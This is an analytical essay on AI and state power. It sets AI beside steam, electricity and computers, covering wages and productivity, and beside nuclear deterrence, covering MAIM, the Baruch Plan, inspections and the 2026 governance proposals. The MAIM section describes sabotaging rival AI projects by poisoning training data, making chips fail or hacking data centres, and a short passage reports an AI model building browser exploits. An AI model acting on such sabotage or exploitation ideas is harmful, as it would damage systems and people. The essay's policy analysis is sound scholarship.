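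AI also helps armies choose targets faster. Emelia Probasco, of Georgetown University, found that a US Army unit using the Maven system could do with about 20 people what took about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Faster targeting can also be less careful. *+972 Magazine* reported in 2024 that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often approved a target in about 20 seconds although they knew the system was wrong in about one in ten cases. The Israeli army denied that the system chose targets and said that analysts checked each one.

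The country with the best model would not necessarily win wars. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, logistics, minerals and alliances also matter. History gives him some support. In the 1880s, the US economy was already larger than Britain's, but Congress hadn't paid for a strong navy, and a leading congressman doubted that the entire US fleet could survive a battle with one Brazilian warship.

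Even a government that wants to spend more on its military has to wait for weapons to be built. The US began building the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* in 2005, and the ship made its first full deployment in 2023. In the growth example, the leader would have more than 60% of world output before a carrier ordered in the first year was ready to fight. Automated shipyards could shorten the wait, and drones take only weeks to build. But rivals would see the build-up and arm themselves too, and nuclear weapons could deter an attack by a much richer country.

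Software spreads faster than ships, which helps weaker states as well as the leader. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM 5.3, an AI model anyone can download, analyzed Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users. It built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each.

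## What steam, electricity and computers did to workers and states

People often look to three earlier general-purpose technologies, steam, electricity and computers, to judge whether AI will make one country dominant or most workers poorer. Each took decades to make a country noticeably more productive, and the people whose work it replaced were rarely the first to gain.

| | Steam in Britain | Electricity in the US | Computers in the US |
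|---|---|---|---|
| Early commercial use | Watt's engines, 1776 | Edison's New York power station, 1882 | Univac, 1951 |
| Clear effect on national productivity | After 1830 | 1920s | 1995–2004 |
| Who gained first | Mill owners and machine operators | Owners of new factories and their best-paid staff | Graduates and owners of technology companies |
| Who lost | Hand weavers, knitters and lace makers | Some skilled craftsmen | Clerks and factory workers |
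| Real wages | Slow growth until about 1840, then fast | Fast growth around 1920 | Slow growth for many workers after 1973 |
| Effect on states | Britain became the leading industrial power | The US moved far ahead of Britain and Germany | The US stayed ahead of Japan |

### British wages in the age of steam

*Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) estimates that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. The earlier period of slow wage growth is named after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester's workers in 1845. By Allen's figures, labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half in the mid-nineteenth, and had returned to its old level by 1900.

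The slow growth in average wages combined large gains for some workers with large losses for others. In *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (2021), Allen describes what happened to men who wove cloth by hand. Spinning machines made yarn cheap in the 1780s, so merchants wanted more weavers and raised their pay sharply. Those high wages gave inventors a reason to perfect the power loom, and weavers' earnings then collapsed. Hand weavers were still a tenth of the male workforce in 1820. Many moved into other hand trades, such as knitting stockings, and pushed down pay there too. Meanwhile, men's wages in the cotton mills rose.

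Machines completely replaced the women who made lace by hand. The women made five meshes a minute, and plain lace cost 100 shillings a square yard. By the 1850s, steam-powered machines made 40,000 meshes a minute, and the price had fallen to sixpence, a two-hundredth of what it had been. The men who ran the machines formed a union and earned high wages.

Allen's explanation depends on an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1. The new technology needed mills, machines and cities, and Britain had too little capital to build them all quickly, so profits rose. Owners reinvested part of those profits, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital for wages to rise with output. When Allen removed population growth from his simulation, the pause disappeared, because the country no longer had to equip so many extra workers.

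Historians still disagree about whether there was much of a pause in wage growth. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, lists estimates of 12%, 18%, 35% and 46.5% for real wage growth between 1780 and 1840. He also corrects the growth in output per worker to about 39%, so on the highest estimate, real wages grew more than output per worker.

The 35% comes from *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2018), which used 6,800 payments to workers hired by the year. Most other estimates multiply a daily wage by an assumed 250 days of work. Humphries and Weisdorf calculate that people were working well over 300 days a year by the Industrial Revolution. A labourer who goes from 250 days to 300 earns 20% more without any rise in daily pay, so part of the extra income may come from working more days.

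Crafts prefers Allen's wage series to the more optimistic ones, but he thinks Allen used the wrong prices to calculate labour's share of income. Cotton cloth, which Britain exported, became much cheaper, while the food and housing that workers bought did not. A mill worker's wage could therefore buy little more bread than before, even though it was worth a growing amount of cloth to the employer. Using the prices of what Britain produced, Crafts puts labour's share at 55.8% in 1800 and 60.2% in 1860. The share going to profits also rose, mostly at the expense of landowners.

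Crafts concludes that the Industrial Revolution is a poor precedent for the fear that AI will shrink the labour share. That seems right, but some workers, such as weavers around 1830, were still harmed. Wages also don't measure all of the harm. In the 1860s, life expectancy at birth was 33 years in large towns and 46.5 in the countryside, according to the Bank of England's *How does technological progress impact work*.

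Crafts finds that steam contributed little to growth before 1830, more than 60 years after James Watt patented his improved engine. Most of the pause was therefore probably due to machines driven by people or water.

### How much was technology and how much was politics

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that new technology raises wages only if it makes workers more useful instead of merely replacing them, and if workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. One stark example is the cotton gin of 1793, which cleaned raw cotton quickly and made the American South rich. The people who grew the cotton gained nothing, because they were enslaved. The number of enslaved people in the US grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860.

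Acemoglu and Johnson credit much of Britain's later wage growth to railways and other industries that created new jobs, and to unions and the wider vote. The wider vote and legal protection for unions cannot have started the rise, because real wages were growing by the 1840s. Parliament did not give the vote to large numbers of urban working men until 1867 or secure the legal position of unions until 1871.

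Unions and politics may have helped raise British wages. From 1860 to 1900, real wages grew by 1.61% a year and output per worker by only 1.03%. Allen's model, which includes technology and capital but not unions, tracks the division of income less well in those years than before 1860, and politics could account for some of the gap. Parliament had already limited children's working hours in 1833 and removed most import duties on grain in 1846. Removing the duties made bread cheaper, though Allen considers cheap food a minor cause of the wage growth.

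Makrehchi (2025) says in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that bargaining power, the distribution of wages and market concentration shape outcomes more than technology does. This is true of the cotton gin but harder to defend for Britain in the 1840s, when wages rose even though workers had few political rights.

Acemoglu and Johnson want governments to steer innovation towards tools that help workers. Critics such as the economics writer Noah Smith reply that nobody can reliably tell in advance which tools those will be. In 1785, for example, a government that wanted to help weavers would have encouraged spinning machines. Those machines made weavers well paid for a generation, but the high pay then gave employers a reason to replace them. A government can more easily respond afterwards, by supporting people who lose their trade or strengthening their position in the next one.

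### Why factories took 40 years to benefit from electricity

Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light, according to *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990). Both figures took about two more decades to reach half.

The delay came largely from the design of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. At first, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), owners replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, or gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. This saved energy, but energy was only 0.5–3% of production costs.

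The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then put the machines in the order of the work, usually on a single floor, and stop one for repairs without stopping the others. Moving materials had made up over a fifth of the average factory's wage bill, so a better layout saved a lot of labour.

An owner with a working factory had little reason to build a new one. Suppose the old factory costs $90 a day to run, and a new one would cost $75 a day to run plus $20 a day to pay for the building. The new factory would cost $95 a day in total, so the owner keeps the old one. When the old factory wears out, the owner has to pay for a building anyway and chooses the design that costs less to run.

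This helps explain why productivity grew slowly for decades and then surged. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that US manufacturing output, relative to the labour and capital that went into it, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a common cause. Cheaper power from large utilities and a boom in factory building also helped.

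The best evidence on how electrification affected workers comes from individual factories. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, studied North Carolina, where the share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Factories that switched became more productive, and their best-paid workers, including the best-paid women, gained most. As in Autor and Kausik's analysis, workers received a smaller share of output, but average wages rose because total output grew.

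Nationally, the real hourly wage of industrial workers was 50–70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. David and Wright connect this most directly to the end of mass immigration from Europe. More than a million people a year arrived before 1914, but the war and then new laws stopped them. Employers could no longer replace workers so easily, so they began to pay more and keep people longer. Politics as well as electricity therefore explains a good part of the wage rise, and the end of mass immigration left would-be immigrants worse off.

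### Computers and the missing productivity

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995 and by almost 3% a year from then until 2004, after which growth slowed again. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) found that electricity spread more broadly through the economy than computers did, which may be why it produced a longer-lasting improvement.

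*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) attributes part of the delay to investment that statisticians don't count. Suppose a company with 100 employees sells $10 million worth of services a year. It buys new software and has ten employees spend a year redesigning how everyone works. Sales drop to $9 million, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The next year all 100 are back at their usual work, and the new methods raise sales to $11.5 million. Measured productivity rises by 28%. If statisticians had counted the redesign as a $1 million investment, they would have recorded no fall in the first year and a rise of 15% in the second.

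They estimated the size of this hidden investment from share prices. When a dollar of computer equipment went with more than a dollar of extra market value, they counted the difference as training, new procedures and other unrecorded assets. In a later version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that US productivity was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017.

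Hidden investment is real but probably explains only a small part of the slowdown after 2004. The two figures imply that true growth was about 0.3 percentage points a year faster than official growth, but growth had slowed by more than one percentage point. The method also can't easily tell a well-trained workforce from a monopoly, since both raise a company's share price. In a year like 2026, it might count investors' hopes for AI as investment that companies have already made.

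Computers had a clearer effect on the mix of jobs than on total output. They were good at tasks with explicit rules, such as bookkeeping or controlling a machine on an assembly line, many of them in middle-paid jobs. Maarten Goos, Alan Manning and Anna Salomons found in 2014 that middle-paid jobs shrank as a share of employment in all 16 western European countries they studied, by about nine percentage points on average between 1993 and 2010. The shares of well-paid and badly paid jobs both grew, a pattern economists call polarisation.

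In the US, Allen sees a second pause, with almost no rise in employees' average real income since 1973. Other economists find more growth when they include benefits or use a different price index. Technology can't be the only reason for weak wages, because the other rich countries that Autor and Kausik studied bought the same computers, and their labour share did not fall as it did in the US. Job polarisation happened almost everywhere, so computers probably caused much of it. The division of income varied between countries, which suggests that unions, taxes and competition policy affected it more than computers did.

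### Why some countries gained more than others

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that countries became great powers by spreading a general-purpose technology more widely than their rivals did. Many historians have argued instead that a country becomes a great power by dominating the most important new industry. Ding lists their usual examples in a podcast interview with the think tank ECIPE (2025): British cotton, German chemicals, and the cars and electronics in which Japan competed with the US. A single industry is only a small part of an economy, but nearly every industry can use electricity, as he points out in the China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*.

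Ding's first case is Britain, which he thinks owed its lead less to cotton than to the use of iron machinery in many trades. France had excellent scientists and elite engineers, but Britain had more ordinary mechanics who could install a machine and keep it running. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the US pulled ahead overall. Ding credits machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American companies used to make goods as different as sewing machines and bicycles. He also credits American colleges, which trained many mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the US. But US companies used computers more widely, and US universities taught far more people to program them.

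Three cases are too few to settle the question, particularly as the US won two of them. The US also had a huge domestic market, plentiful resources and millions of immigrants, and might have overtaken Germany with any set of technologies. Japan's growth slowed after a property crash and as its population aged. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since rich countries can afford more machines.

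Another weakness is that Ding decides in hindsight which technology mattered. He puts machine tools, not electricity, at the centre of America's rise, because electricity raised productivity too late to explain it. He may well be right, but the theory is hard to apply in advance, since someone in 1890 who knew that wide adoption would decide the contest would still have had to guess which technology to adopt.

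Ding's argument also barely covers countries that can't buy the technology. Britain banned the emigration of skilled artisans until 1824 and the export of many textile machines until 1843, with little success. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English mill, left in 1789 and had spinning machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790, built largely from memory. Nobody could rebuild one of ASML's chip-making machines that way. A country that uses AI everywhere but buys all its chips from abroad could be very productive and still have to give in to its supplier's demands.

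### Whether AI is following the same path

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Among computing and publishing companies, the share is above 60%. Adoption has been quick for a technology that most people first tried four years earlier. But a company counts as a user even if its staff only draft emails with a chatbot, while the figures for electricity measure the share of factory power that came from electric motors. In a Gallup survey from the third quarter of 2026, 16% of US employees said they used AI at work every day.

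Software development, where AI has spread furthest, looks like a factory that has bought an electric motor but kept its old shafts. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that researchers Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

For example, suppose a team spends 36 of every 100 hours on a software release writing code, and the rest deciding what to build, testing it and checking it for mistakes. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast, the 36 hours shrink to 13 and the total to 77, so the same team can release 30% more. Even if writing code took no time, the gain would be only 56%, so larger gains require changes to the other 64 hours.

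Companies may manage those changes faster than factory owners did, because they don't need a new building, they already have computers and internet connections, and AI can help with the testing and the redesign. But it may not be worth reorganising a bank around a model that will be out of date in six months. US productivity is still growing at close to its long-run average rate, so the surge has not yet begun.

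### What changes if AI can also do the new jobs

After steam, electricity and computers each spread, displaced workers or their children found work that machines couldn't do. A weaver's granddaughter could become a typist because typing still needed a person. David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 60% of US workers in 2018 had jobs that didn't exist in 1940. If AI can learn each new job as soon as someone invents it, displaced workers can no longer rely on new kinds of jobs. A translator who retrains to check AI translations, for example, may find that AI does that too.

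Horses went through both stages. The number of horses and mules in the US grew throughout the railway age, because people needed them to carry goods to and from the station. It peaked at about 26 million in the 1910s. Tractors and lorries could then do nearly everything a horse did, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left.

Allen's explanation for the end of the pause would no longer apply either. In nineteenth-century Britain, more machines eventually meant higher wages because each machine needed people to run it. In Restrepo's model of full automation, once computers can do all the essential work, adding more of them no longer raises wages. Unions would also find it harder to recover, because the lace workers who organised successfully were the men who operated the machines, and self-operating machines would not need them. But people today, unlike the weavers, can vote before they lose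 their jobs.

The long delay might not recur with AI either. If AI can test software, rearrange an office and train its own replacement, companies could make the kind of changes in a few years that took factories 40 years. Workers would then have less time to retire or change trades, and governments less time to respond.

Ding's argument would also change. In his cases, the countries that adopted a technology fastest had the most people who could install and maintain it. If AI can do that work, a country could make up for a shortage of engineers with more chips and electricity, but it would depend more on whoever sells them.

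## How far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds

Steam, electricity and computers gradually changed which states were powerful by changing how people worked, whereas nuclear weapons changed relations between states directly, through the threat of destruction. Nuclear weapons are not a general-purpose technology. Warheads produce nothing, and nuclear reactors, the main civilian use of the same physics, supply only about 9% of the world's electricity. Apart from making mass armies less necessary, nuclear weapons barely affected production, wages or tax revenue. AI could change all of these, so nuclear history is mainly useful for thinking about what states do when they fear a rival's lead.

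### What the US gained from its monopoly

The US was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), two senior science officials had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet test still surprised most American intelligence and military planners.

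The US gained surprisingly little political advantage from its nuclear monopoly. Secretary of State James Byrnes at first took a hard line with the Soviet Union, but turned to cooperation in late 1945 when he saw that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations. Over the next three years, the Soviet Union tightened its control of eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. One reason the monopoly helped so little is that the threat to use the bomb was hard to believe. The US had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, and destroying the cities of a recent ally would have been far out of proportion to a dispute over Poland. The bomb may have deterred a Soviet invasion of western Europe, but nobody knows whether Stalin ever wanted to invade.

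A country with a similar lead in AI might gain more, because it could use AI every day to produce goods, spy on rivals or break into their computers, without having to threaten mass killing.

### Retaliation and the two-tier order

The world's stock of nuclear weapons grew from about 170 in 1949 to more than 10,000 in 1959. A larger arsenal stopped giving much advantage once each side could retaliate after a surprise attack. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and an attack destroys 95% of them. The remaining 50 could destroy 50 cities. If the attacker builds more missiles and destroys 97%, it could still lose 30 cities, so attacking is hardly more attractive. Submarines made retaliation more certain because they were hard to find. Strategists called the resulting standoff mutual assured destruction, or MAD.

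The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divided countries into two tiers. The five that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep theirs, but promised to negotiate disarmament. The others promised never to acquire any and accepted inspections, and in return they could get civilian nuclear technology. President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine have it today, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which never signed the treaty, and North Korea, which withdrew. The total stayed lower than Kennedy feared partly because of the treaty and partly because American protection gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb.

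### Where AI differs

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium, with few civilian uses | Advanced chips, which also do ordinary commercial work |
| What outsiders can see | Tests, missile silos and most large enrichment plants | Large data centres, but not what the chips are doing |
| Owners | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Civilian value | Modest | Very large |
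| Ease of copying | Every bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium | A stolen model can run on any suitable computers |
| Threshold | A successful test | No agreed sign |
| Deterring an attack | Usually possible, because the victim can identify the attacker | Harder, because hackers can hide and a terrorist may have no territory to threaten |

Zaidi and Dafoe list several of these differences. They also considered AI much less secret than nuclear technology, but that difference has shrunk because the leading AI developers have published less since then. Another of their points, which matters more for rivalry, is that a state gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate, whereas nobody has identified a level of AI beyond which further progress stops being useful.

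Makrehchi sees the speed of diffusion as the main difference, and thinks traditional treaties may be too slow for AI. The American lead over China is much shorter than the four-year atomic monopoly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the lead would roughly double, to 13 to 14 months, if Chinese developers couldn't follow American ones closely. It concludes that the US could slow down somewhat without an agreement and still keep its lead, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. Soviet scientists also copied, with the help of spies in the Manhattan Project, but they still had to produce their own plutonium.

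### The proposal to deter a bid for dominance

Nuclear powers would have most to fear from a rival's lead in AI if it threatened their ability to retaliate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AI might locate hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence work. They argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's project before it got that far, and that if every government knows this, none should try to dominate. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and think it already describes the situation between the leading AI powers.

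Sabotage could start with spying and secret tampering, such as corrupting a model's training data or making its chips fail. If that didn't work, a state could openly hack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten things unrelated to AI. A developer could try to protect its data centre by building it underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and that the project could cost several hundred billion dollars. The data centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

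Attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer precedent for MAIM than MAD is, because MAIM is meant to stop states from developing something new, while MAD discourages them from using weapons they already have. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by expanding its nuclear programme in secret. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite, damaged Iranian centrifuges but only delayed Iran's programme. The US considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in the early 1960s but didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

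MAIM also has to work more reliably than nuclear deterrence. Suppose a state gains G if its bid for dominance succeeds and loses C if a rival sabotages it, and p is the probability of successful sabotage. The bid is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × G > p × C

If G is 100 and C is 50, the rival can deter the bid only if p is above two-thirds. An 80% chance of noticing the project in time and an 80% chance of then disabling it are not enough, because together they make p 64%. Nuclear retaliation would do so much damage that a small chance of it can be enough. If C is 10,000, a p of 1% deters the bid.

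Detecting a dangerous project in time may be difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states need only an unknown flaw in an iPhone or the messaging program Slack to spy on most AI companies. They add that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. They are probably right that a capable intelligence agency could break into most AI companies. But the agency would also have to understand what it found, and a better training method might fit in a few pages of code and need no new data centre.

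It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI research that needs no people. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research, and a rival might decide that the danger point is 50%, or 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, but they acknowledge that the problem of defining thresholds has no lasting solution. They also say a state should expect sabotage if any rival considers its project an unacceptable risk, so in practice the most nervous government would set the limit.

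The most serious danger is that sabotage leads to war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which considers deterrence promising overall, warns that if AI projects become very hard to hack, missile strikes will be the only threat left. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. They recommend better cyberweapons, a clear understanding of which actions count as more serious, and data centres far from cities. These measures would help, but a government might still mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage by its rival. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, which also makes real sabotage easy to hide.

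*Against racing to AGI* also predicts that deterrence will slow AI progress rather than stop it permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They see the standoff as temporary and hope it will persuade states to accept inspections so that those states can develop AI without being attacked.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The US proposed international control of atomic energy while it was still the only country with the bomb. In March 1946, a government committee advised by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer concluded that inspections alone would not be enough. It wanted a UN authority to own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could help make a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among countries, so that none would have a big advantage if the arrangement collapsed. Countries would be allowed to run their own power stations on fuel that was useless for weapons,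 but it turned out that nobody could make such fuel.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN that June, made it tougher. Under his version, no country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union would have to allow a survey of its resources at the start, while the US would give up its bombs only at the end. Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed nearly the opposite order. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, and the veto would remain.

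Each side wanted the other to take the first big risk. If Baruch's plan had collapsed halfway, the US would still have had its bombs and would have learned a lot about Soviet uranium. If Gromyko's had collapsed, the US would have had no bombs, and the Soviet Union could have continued its own programme in secret. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect ended its chances.

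Zaidi and Dafoe think international control would have failed even without Baruch's changes, because the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. By mid-1946, both were negotiating largely for propaganda, and neither had paused its bomb programme. Even so, the only nuclear power had officially offered to give up its weapons, which Zaidi and Dafoe attribute partly to the shock of the war and of Hiroshima. AI has produced no comparable shock, but they argued in 2021 that today's great powers know more about each other and that their interests conflict less.

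The US and China would face the same problem of who goes first. The US would have to show inspectors the data centres that give it a lead, and China might have to reveal how many smuggled chips it has.

### What inspections later achieved

Governments made more progress when they sought narrower agreements. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963, the American and Soviet positions on banning all nuclear tests differed only in the number of inspections. The US wanted at least seven a year to check whether tremors were earthquakes or underground tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. They settled for banning tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. Underground testing continued for decades.

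The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which the UN's members founded in 1957, mainly checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. It doesn't own mines or reactors, though Oppenheimer's group had wanted an international agency to do so. Before 1991, its inspectors visited the sites Iraq had declared and missed a large secret programme nearby. Many countries have since given them wider access. In the early 1990s, inspectors confirmed that South Africa had dismantled its six bombs. They also found that North Korea had lied about its plutonium, but they could not stop it from building a bomb.

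Inspections between the superpowers went further. Under a 1987 treaty, the US and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and for 13 years each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000 today. But New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. In November, the leaders of the US, China and Russia promised talks on nuclear risks but no limits or inspections, according to Amuse on X's *China Will Soon Have 1,000 Nuclear Missiles*.

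Nuclear inspectors can weigh the material needed for a bomb, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one. Inspectors of AI could count chips, but the same chips could be used to answer customers' questions one day and train a forbidden model the next. To tell the difference, inspectors would have to look at what the chips are running, which could expose trade or military secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could do the inspecting and report only whether a site is complying, but both sides would then have to trust the inspecting AI. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, advises experts to start on such technical problems now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and stresses the importance of exact definitions.

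### The proposals of November 2026

The Paris Call, which President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November, borrows more from the way countries handle nuclear accidents than from arms control. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments agreed to warn one another quickly if radiation might cross a border. Signatories of the Paris Call similarly promise to share alerts about serious AI incidents and to develop common methods of testing models. Developers also promise to be able to shut their models down. Outside testing is less certain, since developers will support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

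The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, including Britain, Japan, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies a day after the launch. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration is weak, which is fair because it sets no shared limits on risk.

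On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that people trust nuclear energy, aviation and medicine because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He was comparing AI with nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons, and the comparison fits fairly well because private companies often run both AI systems and power stations. But each country licenses its own reactors, and the International Atomic Energy Agency can't close an unsafe one.

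Participants at the Barbados summit where Guterres made his first appeal also wanted regional pools of chips for poorer countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offered countries access to civilian nuclear technology, but in exchange for a promise not to build weapons. The participants did not propose that recipients make a comparable promise, so the countries that own the chips would have less reason to share them.

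Britain wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI does good. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish draft international standards and offer its expertise to other countries. This follows the nuclear precedent of doing the technical work first. But the compact has no treaty text yet, and independent experts can check a developer only if the developer or its government gives them access.

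OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* makes the proposal that most resembles the treaties that capped missiles. It calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and these limits could rise as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal would set the limits mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Better models have lower perplexity. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4.

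A single number such as perplexity makes negotiation easier, but outsiders can't measure it by satellite, as they could count missile silos. Developers would have to agree on the test text and let somebody check the results. Later training could also make a model much better at hacking without improving its perplexity, so other tests would be needed too, as OpenAI accepts. OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September for safety work without knowing whether its competitors followed comparable standards, which is the kind of doubt arms-control inspections are meant to remove.

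None of these proposals can do much to limit competition between states without the US and China. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But governments can change their minds quickly after a fright. The US and the Soviet Union had argued about a test ban for years before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and they signed their first one less than ten months after it.
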